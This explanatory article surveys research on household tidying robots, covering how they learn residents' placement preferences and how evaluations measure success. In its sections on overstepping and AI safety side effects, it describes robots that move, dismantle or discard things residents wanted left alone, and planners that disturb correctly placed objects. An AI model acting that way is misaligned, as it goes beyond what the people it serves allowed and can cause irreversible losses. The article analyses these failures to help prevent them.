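# How home robots can learn where people want their things and what to leave alone

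## What a tidying robot has to decide

A tidying robot is a mobile machine with at least one arm that picks up objects in a home and puts them away. Laboratories have built such robots for years, and the first household models now work in private homes. Much of the engineering goes into seeing, grasping and getting around furniture. The robot also has to decide which objects to leave alone and where to put the rest, and the right answers depend on the people who live there.

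Roboticists call the general task rearrangement. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as bringing an environment from a starting state to any one of a set of acceptable goal states, using only the robot's sensors and some specification of the goal. For tidying, the problem has four parts: a set of objects, a set of receptacles, a current arrangement and a goal arrangement. A receptacle is any place an object can be put, such as a drawer, shelf, basket or bin. The current arrangement pairs each object with the place it occupies now, and the goal arrangement pairs each object with the place where it should end up. A robot with good cameras can discover most of the first three parts, but only a resident knows the goal arrangement.

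An invented couple, Ana and Ben, have a white sock, a navy shirt and a half-built Lego car on their living-room floor. Their coffee table holds an empty drinks can, an unopened one and a scrap of paper with a handwritten number. The robot can move each object to a drawer, a closet, a shelf, the fridge or a recycling bin, or leave it where it is. Six options for each of six objects make 6⁶ = 46,656 possible outcomes, and Ana would be happy with very few of them. She wants the sock in the drawer, the shirt in the closet, the empty can in the recycling bin and the other three things left where they are, though Ben may disagree about some of this.

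### Why nobody can write the goal down

Ana could dictate a list of where six objects belong, but a list for a whole home would be much longer. *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (Arnold, Graesch and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of 32 Los Angeles families, carried out between 2001 and 2005, in which researchers photographed the rooms and counted the possessions in plain sight. In the first home they analysed, a house of 980 square feet, two bedrooms and the living room held 2,260 visible objects, not counting anything inside drawers, boxes and cabinets. At ten seconds an object, a resident would need more than six hours to say where they all belong. The families had two working parents and young children and lived in a rich country, so the count is probably high by world standards, but even a tenth as many objects would be tedious to list.

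The list would also go out of date. Arnold and colleagues estimate that each new child adds about 30 percent to a family's inventory during the preschool years alone. And many entries would need conditions, since a drinks can belongs in one place when full and in another when empty. In *Housekeep*, a benchmark for tidying virtual houses, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint about writing a rule for where every object can or cannot go.

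Batra and colleagues describe several other ways to specify a goal. Ana could give the robot a photograph of the tidy room, but it wouldn't show where to put anything outside the camera's view, including the contents of closed drawers. She could give an instruction in words, but many different arrangements would satisfy "tidy the living room". Or she could let the robot look round the home when it is tidy and later ask it to put everything back that way. This last method suits a kitchen after a messy evening, but it doesn't directly show where to put a shirt that Ben has bought since.

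Some tests give the robot the household's preferences in advance. In the room-tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, a "household memory" specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. This fairly tests whether a robot can carry out preferences it has been given, but in an ordinary home somebody would have to write the memory. Collin and Ayub (2026) point out in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* that household rules develop over time without anyone recording them, and that some of them defy common sense. One resident keeps things on open surfaces because anything out of sight is soon forgotten, while another displays the things she loves and hides the rest.

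### Common sense and personal preference

A robot can work out part of the missing goal without knowing anything about Ana. For example, milk goes in the fridge in nearly every home that has one. A language model, which is trained on text and can summarise examples, answer questions and propose plans, has learned much of this shared knowledge from that text.

People differ, however, on where shirts belong. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, observe that one person wants them in a drawer, another on a shelf and a third hanging in a closet. Each of these is a placement preference, a particular resident's view of which receptacle an object belongs in, and a robot cannot work out Ana's from general knowledge.

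Kant and colleagues tested how much people agree about where household objects belong. They showed 372 people an object and a room, and asked them to sort the room's receptacles into places where the object belongs, places where it turns up before someone tidies, and places where it would hardly ever be. People agreed relatively well about tools, stationery and sports equipment, which tend to have specific homes. They agreed much less about fruit, medicines and packaged food. Agreement on most objects was only fair to moderate on a standard statistical scale, even after the researchers discarded the least consistent fifth of the answers.

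Kant and colleagues count a placement as correct when more than half of the annotators chose it. This is reasonable for a test of common sense, but it builds in a known error for a robot in one particular home. If a resident agrees with the minority about where the medicines go, the robot will put them in the wrong place every time.

Common sense is limited in much the same way when a robot has to decide what to do with an object, as opposed to where to put it. For *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected photographs of real cluttered surfaces from 51 participants, covering 308 objects on 70 surfaces. Five annotators per object then picked the most appropriate of five ways to tidy it. The annotators agreed 67 percent of the time on average. Some of the disagreement may have been about what state the object was in, since each option paired a state with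 an action. Even so, a robot that always followed the most popular answer would go against many people's judgment.

A robot can combine general knowledge of where people expect things to be with knowledge of what a particular resident cares about. In a study reported in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated statements about their reasons. Their answers supported four considerations: whether an object fits the space, whether frequently used things are easy to reach, whether things used together sit together, and whether other people would expect to find the object there. The researchers wrote a scoring function for each consideration and added up the four scores, weighting each by how much it matters to the resident. A language model supplies the score for what people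 would expect, but the weights have to come from the resident. Two residents might agree that mugs conventionally go in a cabinet, but the one who cares most about reach will want them by the kettle.

Common sense is a good default for a robot that has just arrived in a home. It reduces the number of things a resident has to explain, but the resident still has to explain the rest.

### Misplacement and overstepping

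So far, the only possible mistake has been a misplacement, where the robot puts an object it was free to move in the wrong receptacle. For example, it might put Ana's navy shirt in the drawer when she wanted it in the closet. Researchers usually measure success here by placement accuracy, the share of objects that end up in the receptacle the resident would have chosen.

Taking the Lego car apart and putting the bricks neatly on the shelf is a different kind of mistake, because Ana wanted the robot not to touch the car. Overstepping means moving, opening, altering or discarding something that the resident wanted left alone. A robot can overstep constantly even when its placements are perfect.

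Suppose the robot clears the whole room. It puts the sock in the drawer, the shirt in the closet and the empty can in the recycling bin, all as Ana wished. It also moves the unopened can to the fridge, dismantles the Lego car and throws away the scrap of paper. Its placement accuracy is 100 percent on the three objects it was free to move, but it also disturbed three it should have left alone. Those three mistakes are not equally easy to undo. Ana can get the unopened can back in a few seconds, but rebuilding the car might take an evening, and the number on the paper may be gone for good.

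Counting all six objects together would lower the score to 50 percent, but it would treat the can and the lost number as equally serious. Batra and colleagues proposed a stricter rule: a robot must pass a "do no harm" test on everything outside its task or score zero overall. The robot that cleared the room would score zero, but so would a robot that sat in its charging dock all day, because it completed nothing, and one whose only mistake was moving the can. Batra and colleagues let the designer of a test decide which disturbances count, so the designer still has to know what the resident minds.

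Many evaluations cannot detect whether a robot moves things it should leave alone. Wu and colleagues report that their robot put away 85 percent of objects correctly in real rooms, a strong result for 2023. However, its task was to keep picking things up until the floor was clear, so the test included no objects that the robot should have left in place. More recent tests have begun to check for this. *RobotAgentBench*, for example, requires that objects already in their correct places stay undisturbed.

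Some direct evidence also suggests that knowing where to put things and knowing when not to are separate skills. Collin and Ayub built a test in which the right answer for some objects is to abstain from placing them. A method that relied on a language model chose the right place for 30 percent of the objects that had one, and correctly abstained on 22 percent of the objects that did not. A small model trained only on one user's earlier arrangements scored 17 percent on placement and 56 percent on abstention. Neither is close to ready for a home, and the small model's abstention score may partly reflect a general tendency not to place objects. A language model also generated the preferences by simulating ten types of householder, and no human checked them. Even so, ranking the two systems by placement gives the opposite order from ranking them by abstention.

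To avoid overstepping, a robot needs to know more about an object than where to store it. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching household robots about people's belongings, includes who owns the object, what it means to that person emotionally and what special use they make of it. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) cites an earlier finding that people have strong enough feelings about robots organising their personal items to suggest that a robot should ask before deciding where to store them.

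### The cleaning robot in AI safety

The same difficulty appears in AI safety research, where a cleaning robot became a standard illustration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five ways a machine-learning system can cause accidents.

One problem is side effects, which are changes that the task did not require and people did not want. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker than going around it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains "many different kinds of 'vase'", including electrical sockets and the walls, and nobody can list them all beforehand. The robot gives no weight to anything the designer leaves out of the reward. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest looking for general methods, such as a penalty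 for changing the environment.

The job and the damage are easy to tell apart in the example of the box and the vase, but harder to tell apart when the robot is tidying. In Ana's living room, the robot should carry away a sock, but carrying away a half-built car would do damage. Penalizing every change would discourage both actions, so the robot has to find out which changes Ana wants.

Amodei and colleagues use rubbish to illustrate another problem, which they call scalable oversight. The problem is how to get good behaviour when the real test of it is impractical to run often. The office robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that might, such as a stray cellphone. Asking everyone in the office whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but the robot can hardly do that after each item. It has to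 extrapolate from a few answers, and may do so badly.

Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence, instead of having someone specify it fully in advance. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than they get to demonstrate. For example, a person who has never seen a scorpion may still not want one in the bedroom. Similarly, Ana has never had a chance to show a robot how she feels about dismantled Lego.

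### Six objects, several decisions

To put away the sock and the shirt, the robot has to generalise from examples. If Ana has shown it where a grey sock and a black shirt go, it has to work out whether she sorts by colour, by type of garment or by something else. It can also use what is already in the drawer as a clue. If the shirt belongs to Ben, though, Ana's habits may be the wrong ones to follow.

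The two cans can look identical from across the room, but one is empty and somebody may be about to open the other. The robot has to check whether each can is full before it does anything, and recognise that a full one can stay on the table. It should also leave the Lego car alone because the car is unfinished. If Ben is the one building it, the robot also has to decide whether Ana may tell it to pack the car away.

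The scrap of paper is a harder case than the wrapper or the cellphone because it looks like rubbish but may matter as much as the phone. If Ana saved the number in her phone last week, she no longer needs the paper, but otherwise it may be the only copy. The robot's camera records the same image in both cases, so the robot has to decide whether to ask her or throw the paper out.

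## Turning a few examples into rules for new objects

Ana can show a robot where a handful of things belong, but the robot will soon find something she never mentioned. It then has to guess the rule behind her examples and apply it to the new object. Several earlier systems based this guess on other people's preferences, which somebody first had to collect in large numbers. Wu and colleagues used only the resident's own examples, which they asked an off-the-shelf language model to summarise. They tested the method in text and then on TidyBot, a wheeled robot with one arm.

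### From four garments to a rule

Before the robot starts, the resident tells it in writing where a few objects go. In the main example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The system rewrites this as a few lines of code that list the objects and receptacles and give one command for each placement. The last line begins with "Summary", and the language model completes it with a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. Wu and colleagues chose code because language models train on a lot of it and other software can easily read the output.

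A second prompt contains the one-sentence summary, without the four examples behind it, and a list of new garments. The language model fills in a receptacle for each garment, using the summary as its only information about where the resident wants things stored. It puts black socks and navy socks in the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt in the drawer.

The robot learns how to put things away by the same method. It can place an object in a receptacle or toss it in from a short distance, and the resident gives examples of each. The language model might infer from these examples that the robot should place shirts and toss socks.

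The summary also helps the robot recognise objects. Another prompt extracts the nouns from the rule, here "light-colored clothing" and "dark-colored clothing". These become the only labels available to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The robot doesn't have to recognise a beige shirt as such, as long as CLIP matches it more closely with light clothing than with dark. Wu and colleagues tested this on 222 close-up pictures from the robot's trials. CLIP picked the right label 95.5 percent of the time when choosing among the summary's categories, 70.7 percent when choosing among the names of the objects in that scenario, and 52.3 percent when choosing among the names from all the scenarios.

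Once the rules and labels are ready, the robot repeats the same steps for each object. An overhead camera finds the nearest object on the floor, and the robot drives over and takes a close-up picture. CLIP assigns the object to a category, and the rules determine which receptacle it goes in and whether the robot places or tosses it. The robot then picks up the object, carries it over and puts it away. It stops when it finds nothing more on the floor.

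### How well the summaries generalised

To test the rules without a robot, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios, divided equally among living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, with two example placements and two new objects for each receptacle. The method put 91.2 percent of the benchmark's 672 new objects in the right receptacle.

When the language model was given the same examples but had to place the new objects without first summarizing them, accuracy fell to 78.5 percent, and the error rate more than doubled. The clothes example suggests why. Without a summary, the model put all the new socks in the drawer and all the new shirts in the closet, although the resident had put a yellow shirt in the drawer. It gave the same answer when it had no examples, so it seems to have relied on common sense, which got only 45.6 percent of the new objects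 right across the benchmark.

Three other methods put each new object with the example that had the most similar name. One measured similarity with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges words by kind, and scored 67.5 percent. The other two compared numerical representations of the names from trained models, scoring 77.8 percent with RoBERTa and 83.7 percent with CLIP. These methods have trouble when the resident sorts by something other than the kind of object. For example, they might put navy socks with white socks even if she sorts by colour.

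The summaries worked best when people sorted by function, such as winter clothes in one place and summer clothes in another (93.9 percent), and worst when people sorted by an attribute, such as plastic or metal (85.6 percent). The paper's main example, separating light clothes from dark ones, is a case of sorting by attribute.

Most of the remaining errors came from the summaries. When a person wrote the summary and the language model only had to apply it, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. The most common fault was listing only the example objects, which gives no guidance about other objects. Another was merging receptacles, so that "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" became "drawers" and the robot could no longer tell which one to use.

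Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare the summary method with the CLIP method. In each of 24 scenarios, participants judged which method's placements better fitted the examples, without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the summary method 46.9 percent of the time and the CLIP method 19.1 percent, and otherwise had no preference. This is good evidence that the summaries capture what a human reader would take from the examples. But the participants were judging someone else's preferences, and none of them had to find their own belongings in the places the methods chose.

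### On a real floor

TidyBot's 85 percent success rate in real rooms comes from eight scenarios with ten objects each. The robot attempted each scenario three times, for a total of 240 objects, and took about 15 to 20 seconds per object.

Given an object's category, the language model chose the right receptacle and the right way of putting the object away every time. The overhead camera found only 92.5 percent of the objects, CLIP put 95.5 percent of those in the right category, and the robot's movements succeeded 96.2 percent of the time. Multiplying these three rates gives the overall success rate of 85 percent. CLIP's main error was labeling something in the background instead of the object in front of the robot. It also tended to match a phrase like "white socks" to anything white.

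The trials were easier for the robot than Ana's living room would be. The researchers told it where every receptacle was, and it relied on cameras above the room to find its position. It could not drive over objects, so it would have struggled on a very cluttered floor.

### Several rules fit the same examples

"Dark clothes go in the closet" fits all four garments in the example, but so do other rules.

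| Rule | White shirt | Navy shirt | Navy socks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes go in the closet, light clothes in the drawer | Drawer | Closet | Closet |
| Dark shirts go in the closet, everything else in the drawer | Drawer | Closet | Drawer |
| Purple and black shirts go in the closet, everything else in the drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |

The resident's examples include light shirts, dark shirts and light socks, but no dark socks, so they don't show whether she cares about the colour of socks. If she added a pair of black socks and put them in the closet, only the general rule about dark clothes would still fit her examples. If she put them in the drawer, both rules about shirts would still fit, and they would still give different places for the navy shirt.

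More examples help, but people won't have the patience to give one for every combination of distinctions. Suppose a garment can be dark or light, a shirt or not, woollen or not, Ana's or Ben's, clean or dirty, and for summer or winter. Those six distinctions make 2⁶ = 64 kinds of garment, and ten examples can cover at most ten of them. To place the rest, the robot has to assume that some distinctions don't matter.

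Researchers have also studied this difficulty outside tidying. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced a test in which every example fits more than one task, so a model has to use the instruction or further examples to identify the intended one. In work on household agents, *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) similarly treats each demonstration as one that may show several regularities at once. The agent must find the preference most probable given all the demonstrations, the current request and the current surroundings. Which regularities matter can change from one request to the next.

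When several rules fit the examples, one natural choice is the simplest. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether language models choose this way, using invented worlds so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The models did so with high accuracy when the categories formed a shallow hierarchy and a single hypothesis explained the observations. A home usually has many rules at once, which makes the problem harder.

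Even a model that always found the simplest rule would sometimes be wrong about Ana. Perhaps she hangs up the purple and black shirts because she wears them to work and doesn't want them to crease. Colour would then be irrelevant, and the language model couldn't infer the real reason from the words "black shirt". Fashae and colleagues found that people also arrange things by how often they use them, which is equally hard to learn from an object's name. The robot could ask Ana about the navy socks, but first it would have to detect that another rule fits.

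The 91.2 percent score probably understates this problem. Each scenario has a consistent sorting rule and one correct place for each object, and participants in the user study rarely favoured the method further from the official answers. Real households are less orderly, and when Ramachandruni and Chernova's *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) tested the method on arrangements made by real people, it placed only 44 percent of objects correctly, even with the newer GPT-4.

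### What newer language models change

The main TidyBot results come from a version of GPT-3, which is now several generations old. An earlier version of GPT-3 scored much lower on new objects with the same method, at 75.7 percent, mainly because it was more likely to list the examples instead of generalising from them.

*LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) reports a small improvement over TidyBot on the same benchmark. Its method treats the example placements as objects already in their receptacles and uses a language model to work out what each receptacle is for. It placed 91.4 percent of objects correctly, against 90.7 percent for TidyBot, when both averages give more weight to sorting criteria with more objects. Most of the gain came from sorting by attribute and from receptacles that hold several categories.

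*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) made a harder comparison using more recent models. It repeated TidyBot's summarising step with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano on three other sets of tasks: ambiguous requests in a kitchen, object placements adapted from Housekeep, and requests to fetch one of several similar items. The table gives the average percentage of choices that matched the user's preferences.

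| Information given to the model | Kitchen requests | Object placements | Fetching items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Examples with answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| A TidyBot-style summary of examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Rules from a conversation with the user | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

Summarising no longer has a large advantage over plain examples. Plain examples did better on two sets of tasks and summaries on one, but the differences are small compared with the variation between models. Newer models may be better at finding a pattern without being told to write it down first, though this is only a partial explanation because the tasks also differ from TidyBot's.

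In the fetching tasks, the examples lacked much of the information the model needed, a limit that a stronger model cannot remove. Users had a strict order of preference within each of ten categories of item, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite, and the model had 11 examples to learn from. Seeing someone choose Coke doesn't reveal whether they prefer Pepsi to Sprite. The summaries therefore did no better than the request alone. The conversational method did far better because it could ask about whatever the examples left open.

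These preferences came from profiles the researchers wrote, and a language model played the user. The results therefore measure how well each method recovers a known set of preferences, not how well it would serve a less consistent person.

### Rules a resident can read

A written rule is easier for a person to correct, even when it is no more accurate. If the robot shows Ana the sentence "dark clothes go in the closet", she can change it to "dark shirts go in the closet and all socks go in the drawer". That one edit covers every sock she owns. If she only moves the navy socks back to the drawer, the robot has one more example and has to guess what she meant by it.

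Correcting a rule is only useful if the robot then obeys it, even when the household's custom is unusual. Current models seem good at this. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social behaviour in household robots, tested this by reversing the household rule in situations that models had already handled correctly, for example from serving elders before children to serving children first. The models still passed in 56 of 57 cases, so they were following the rule they were given rather than just repeating common custom.

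Smaller models that can run on local hardware are less dependable. *From Templates to Natural Language* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tested several of them on human-written instructions from TidyBot's scenarios. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, succeeded on 82 percent of the tests with new objects, and on 95 percent after extra training on an unrelated task, arranging shapes on a grid. After the same training, a smaller model in the same family fell from 55 percent to zero. Some other models scored zero throughout, probably because their output was in the wrong format for the test to run. These differences are a reason to test the exact model that will run in the home.

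Revising a rule to fix one placement can spoil others. Hyk and Saisubramanian's system therefore tests each proposed revision on the decisions the user has judged since the last check, and adopts it only if accuracy on those decisions does not fall. In a test with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers, 8 of 33 proposed revisions passed the check, and final accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without it. The method relies on the user to accept every decision or name the right one, which is a lot of work for people who want a robot to save them effort.

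Many of the rules written with one language model also worked with another, so a resident might be able to keep them when the manufacturer changes the software.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also tried the system with 30 people aged 18 to 30, and 96.7 percent agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. This is encouraging, but people can agree with a rule without foreseeing all its consequences. Ana might approve "dark clothes go in the closet" and object only when she can't find her navy socks. A robot could reduce this risk by showing her a few placements that the rule implies, especially for objects unlike her examples.

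Some newer systems write rules by watching the resident. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a list of rules, each pairing a cue with an action. A model updates the list from video of the day and any feedback. It must treat feedback as authoritative, but when there is none, its instructions favour having the robot do more. If a person does a task that the list assigns to the robot, the model should usually conclude that the cue was too strict and the robot failed to act in time. That will often be right, but Ana may have put the cup away herself because she wanted to. If she doesn't mention it, the robot will become more likely to do it for her.

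### Everything on the floor has to go somewhere

TidyBot clears the floor without checking whether each object should move, and Collin and Ayub criticise personalised tidying methods in general for skipping this check.

A worked example in TidyBot's prompts shows how general rules can misplace objects. Its summary puts clothes on the sofa, snacks in a plastic box, cans in the recycling bin, wooden blocks in the drawer and fruit in a black box. If all six of Ana's and Ben's objects were on the floor and the robot followed these rules, it would put both drinks cans in the recycling, because the category "can" covers full cans as well as empty ones. CLIP might match the half-built Lego car with "wooden block", and the robot would then put it in the drawer.

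The scrap of paper fits none of the five categories, but CLIP always returns one of its labels, so the robot would treat the paper as clothing, a snack, a can, a block or a piece of fruit. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason why CLIP beat two other image models, which sometimes detected nothing. Always returning a label helps when every object has a place to go. In Ana's living room, it would be safer for the robot to classify the paper as unrecognised and leave it alone.

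### Training a planner on a household's preferences

Another approach is to train the language model itself until its plans fit the household. *LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2024) does this in Housekeep's simulated homes, where only some objects are out of place. The robot has to explore the rooms, work out which objects to move and leave the rest where they are. The language model, GPT-3.5, receives a description of what the robot has found so far and writes a plan, such as going to a pan, picking it up and putting it on a counter.

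The training has two stages. First, a program with access to the correct placements produces demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. Each demonstration either explores the home or moves a single object, so that plans can later be clearly judged as good or bad. Second, the model makes its own plans for 20 training tasks, trying each task five times. The researchers keep the plans that put an object in a correct place, train the model on them and repeat the process.

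Han and colleagues score the result in a way that penalises a robot for moving things that were already in the right place. They take the number of correctly placed objects at the end, subtract the number at the start, and divide by the number that were misplaced at the start. If five objects are out of place and the robot fixes two but misplaces three others, it scores (2 − 3) / 5, or −20 percent.

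Before training, the planner had negative scores in all four test homes, from −3.6 to −30.2 percent. Han and colleagues found that negative scores often came from moving correctly placed objects to the wrong receptacles, so those homes would often have been tidier without the robot. After demonstrations and two rounds of self-training, the scores were 29.6, 25.2, 43.3 and 20.4 percent. In the fourth home, the score was 25.7 percent after demonstrations alone, so self-training may not have helped there, although five test tasks are too few to be sure. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so the exact scores will matter less over time than the finding that training on a set of preferences can turn a harmful planner into a somewhat useful one.

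These preferences were the majority view of Housekeep's annotators, not those of a particular household. This may partly explain why a planner trained in one simulated home also improved in another, since the same pool of people supplied the answers for both. A robot moving from Ana's home to a stranger's would not have that advantage.

Training on a real resident's preferences would also take a lot of her time. Each round of self-training requires 100 tidying sessions, five for each of twenty tasks, and somebody has to judge the results. In simulation, the correct answers are already recorded and mistakes don't inconvenience anyone. The trained planner stores what it has learned in its numerical parameters, which Ana can't read or edit. If she decides to keep her mugs in a different cabinet, she can change a written rule in a few seconds, but the planner would need new instructions or more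 training.

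## Reading preferences from the room and from other households

Showing a robot examples and judging its plans take up a resident's time. The robot can also learn from how other people have put away the same kinds of things, and from Ana's own home, since much of what she owns is already where she wants it. Both can help the robot decide where a new packet of rice should go before she has told it anything.

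### Predicting which things belong together

Online shops recommend products by looking at what people with similar tastes bought, a technique known as collaborative filtering. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, by Nichola Abdo and colleagues, applies it to tidying. Shelves differ from one kitchen to the next, so the method predicts whether a person wants two objects on the same shelf, whichever shelf that is. A rating of 1 means together and 0 means apart. The ratings form a large table, with a row for each pair of objects and a column for each person. Nobody rates every pair, so most of the table is empty, and the method fills the gaps with this formula:

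predicted rating = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s · t

Here μ is the average of all the known ratings. The term b(pair) is higher for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and lower for pairs like candy and vinegar. Similarly, b(person) is higher for people who tend to give high ratings. The vectors s and t are short lists of numbers that describe the pair and the person. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives a correction for personal taste. These numbers have no preset meanings. A computer starts with random values and adjusts them until the predictions come close to the known ratings, with a small penalty on large values so that a few ratings don't influence the predictions too much.

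As an invented example, suppose s and t are single numbers, μ is 0.4 and Ana's own bias is zero. Her pasta is next to the tomato sauce, and her rice is on another shelf. The robot records a rating of 1 for the pasta and sauce, and a rating of 0 for each of the two pairs that include the rice.

| Pair | Typical rating, μ + b(pair) | s | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, tomato sauce | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (seen) |
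| Pasta, rice | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 (seen) |
| Rice, tomato sauce | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 (seen) |
| Pancake mix, maple syrup | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 (predicted) |
| Pancake mix, flour | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 (predicted) |
| Maple syrup, flour | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 (predicted) |

Setting t to 1 for Ana reproduces all three ratings the robot has seen. For example, pasta and rice give 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. The same value also predicts her ratings for three things she has just bought.

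To put the objects away, the robot divides them between shelves so that the ratings of the pairs it separates have the smallest possible total. With two free shelves, keeping the pancake mix with the syrup gives a total of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Keeping either the mix or the syrup with the flour would give 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the robot puts the mix with the syrup. For a person with typical tastes, for whom t is 0, it would put the mix with the flour. Finding the best division takes too long when there are many objects, so Abdo and colleagues use a faster approximation called spectral clustering.

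In this example, s is high for pairs that people use together. The real model learned a similar pattern from its data. People rated coffee with honey much as they rated tea with sugar, and one of the closest matches to pasta with tomato sauce was pancakes with maple syrup.

### How far other people's shelves can help

The data came from 1,284 people, who answered online questions about 22 kinds of groceries. To test the predictions on whole arrangements, Abdo and colleagues asked another 15 people to sort 17 groceries onto as many as six shelves. They then removed some of the objects and used the method to put them back. It misplaced 19 percent when one object was missing and 41 percent when ten were missing. With everyone's average ratings instead, the error rates were 36 and 54 percent. When twelve were missing, however, the averages did better, so the five objects left on the shelves were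 apparently too few to show a person's taste.

Fifteen other people tried the same task of completing a stranger's shelves. They misplaced 7 percent of objects when two were missing, and between 24 and 34 percent when four or more were missing, so we shouldn't expect a robot to score 100 percent on this kind of test. In 25 runs, a real robot using the method had to put away two objects with 15 already on the shelves. It chose the right shelf 82 percent of the time, less often than people did with the same amount of evidence.

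Some of the error comes from reducing an arrangement to pairs. Sixteen people rated every pair among 11 objects, so the method had no ratings left to predict. Only five accepted the resulting arrangement unchanged, and on average people moved two objects. A person's own ratings often conflicted. For example, someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce.

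New objects are also difficult because nobody has rated them. The method looks them up in the category listings of online shops and uses the person's ratings of similar products. This worked for most groceries, but the method could not make predictions for bread or candy because, based on the listings, none of the other objects were similar enough.

### Compressing a tidy table into a few numbers

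Collaborative filtering can predict that a fork belongs with a knife, but not which side of the plate it goes on. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduces NeatNet, a neural network that predicts exact positions. It represents a tidy scene as a graph that connects every object to every other. Each object has a position and a numerical description of its name, which is similar for related words like "pen" and "pencil". The network learns which connections matter most, combines the information from all the objects, and reduces the scene to a short preference vector.

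A second part of the network takes the preference vector and a list of objects, and predicts where that person would put each one. Kapelyukh and Johns trained both parts together to reproduce the original scene. The vector is too short to store every position, so it has to capture habits that affect many objects. When the researchers limited it to two numbers, the vectors for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

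Seventy-five people arranged scenes in a web simulator. The researchers trained NeatNet on 67 of them and tested it on the other eight. When they hid one item from a test user's dining table, NeatNet placed it an average of 2.6 cm from where that person had put it. The training users' average position was off by 10.4 cm. The difference was largest for the fork, where NeatNet was off by 1.2 cm and the average position by 15.1 cm. If some people put the fork on the left and others on the right, the average falls in between, where neither group wants it. For the plate, the average position was slightly better than NeatNet's, presumably because nearly everyone puts a plate in the same place.

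The network could also place some objects it had never seen. Test users rated its placement of a laptop 9.2 out of 10. A simpler method scored 1.7. It put the laptop next to the object with the most similar name, the desktop computer, which was under the desk.

These scores come from only eight judges and a few small scenes, so they are weak evidence of performance in a whole home. NeatNet also needs many people to have arranged the same scene. When Ramachandruni and Chernova later trained it on data from fewer people for each piece of furniture, it placed only 28 percent of objects correctly.

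### Doing what most people do

A robot could also ignore individual taste and follow the majority. Housekeep, the virtual tidying benchmark scored by majority vote, measures how well this works. Kant and colleagues took a language model's numerical representations of objects, rooms and receptacles and trained a small network to match them to the annotators' choices. For each object, the robot ranks the rooms and then the receptacles within them. It moves any object whose current place scores too low.

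The robot ended up with 30 percent of the relevant objects in a correct place when it had trained on those kinds of object, and 23 percent when it had not. Much of the difficulty was in finding objects, since even a robot given the annotators' answers reached only 64 percent when it had to explore the house itself. The language model also made mistakes. In some runs the robot saw every misplaced object but moved none of them, and in others it moved objects that were already in the right place.

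Newer models would probably do much better, but disagreement among the annotators sets a limit. Kant and colleagues also tested an ideal robot that knew the whole house and put every object in a place the majority approved. On average, only about 65 percent of annotators agreed with each placement.

### Learning from half-full shelves

If Ana's cereal is on one shelf and her pasta on another, the robot has a good clue about where to put a box of oatmeal. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) trains a model to use only clues like this, with no record of the person's earlier arrangements. The model gives each object a position in an abstract space, and training moves objects that should share a container closer together and other objects farther apart. The model then puts each new object in the container whose contents are closest to it on average.

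The test scenes used four sorting schemes: by class, by shop category, by what a person can do with the object, and one of everything in each container, as when packing lunches. ConSOR had to work out the scheme from the half-finished arrangement. With familiar kinds of object, it completed 98 to 100 percent of scenes without a mistake. Collaborative filtering, which was told the scheme, completed about 90 percent of scenes in three of the schemes. It failed every scene in the one-of-everything scheme, because ratings of which objects belong together can't easily express a scheme that separates identical ones.

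ConSOR relies on the robot knowing which objects somebody has deliberately put away. Ramachandruni and colleagues note that these are easy to identify when the robot is unpacking new groceries, but harder when things are lying around a living room. If the robot treats the drinks cans and Lego on Ana's coffee table as deliberately put away, it may learn to store them together.

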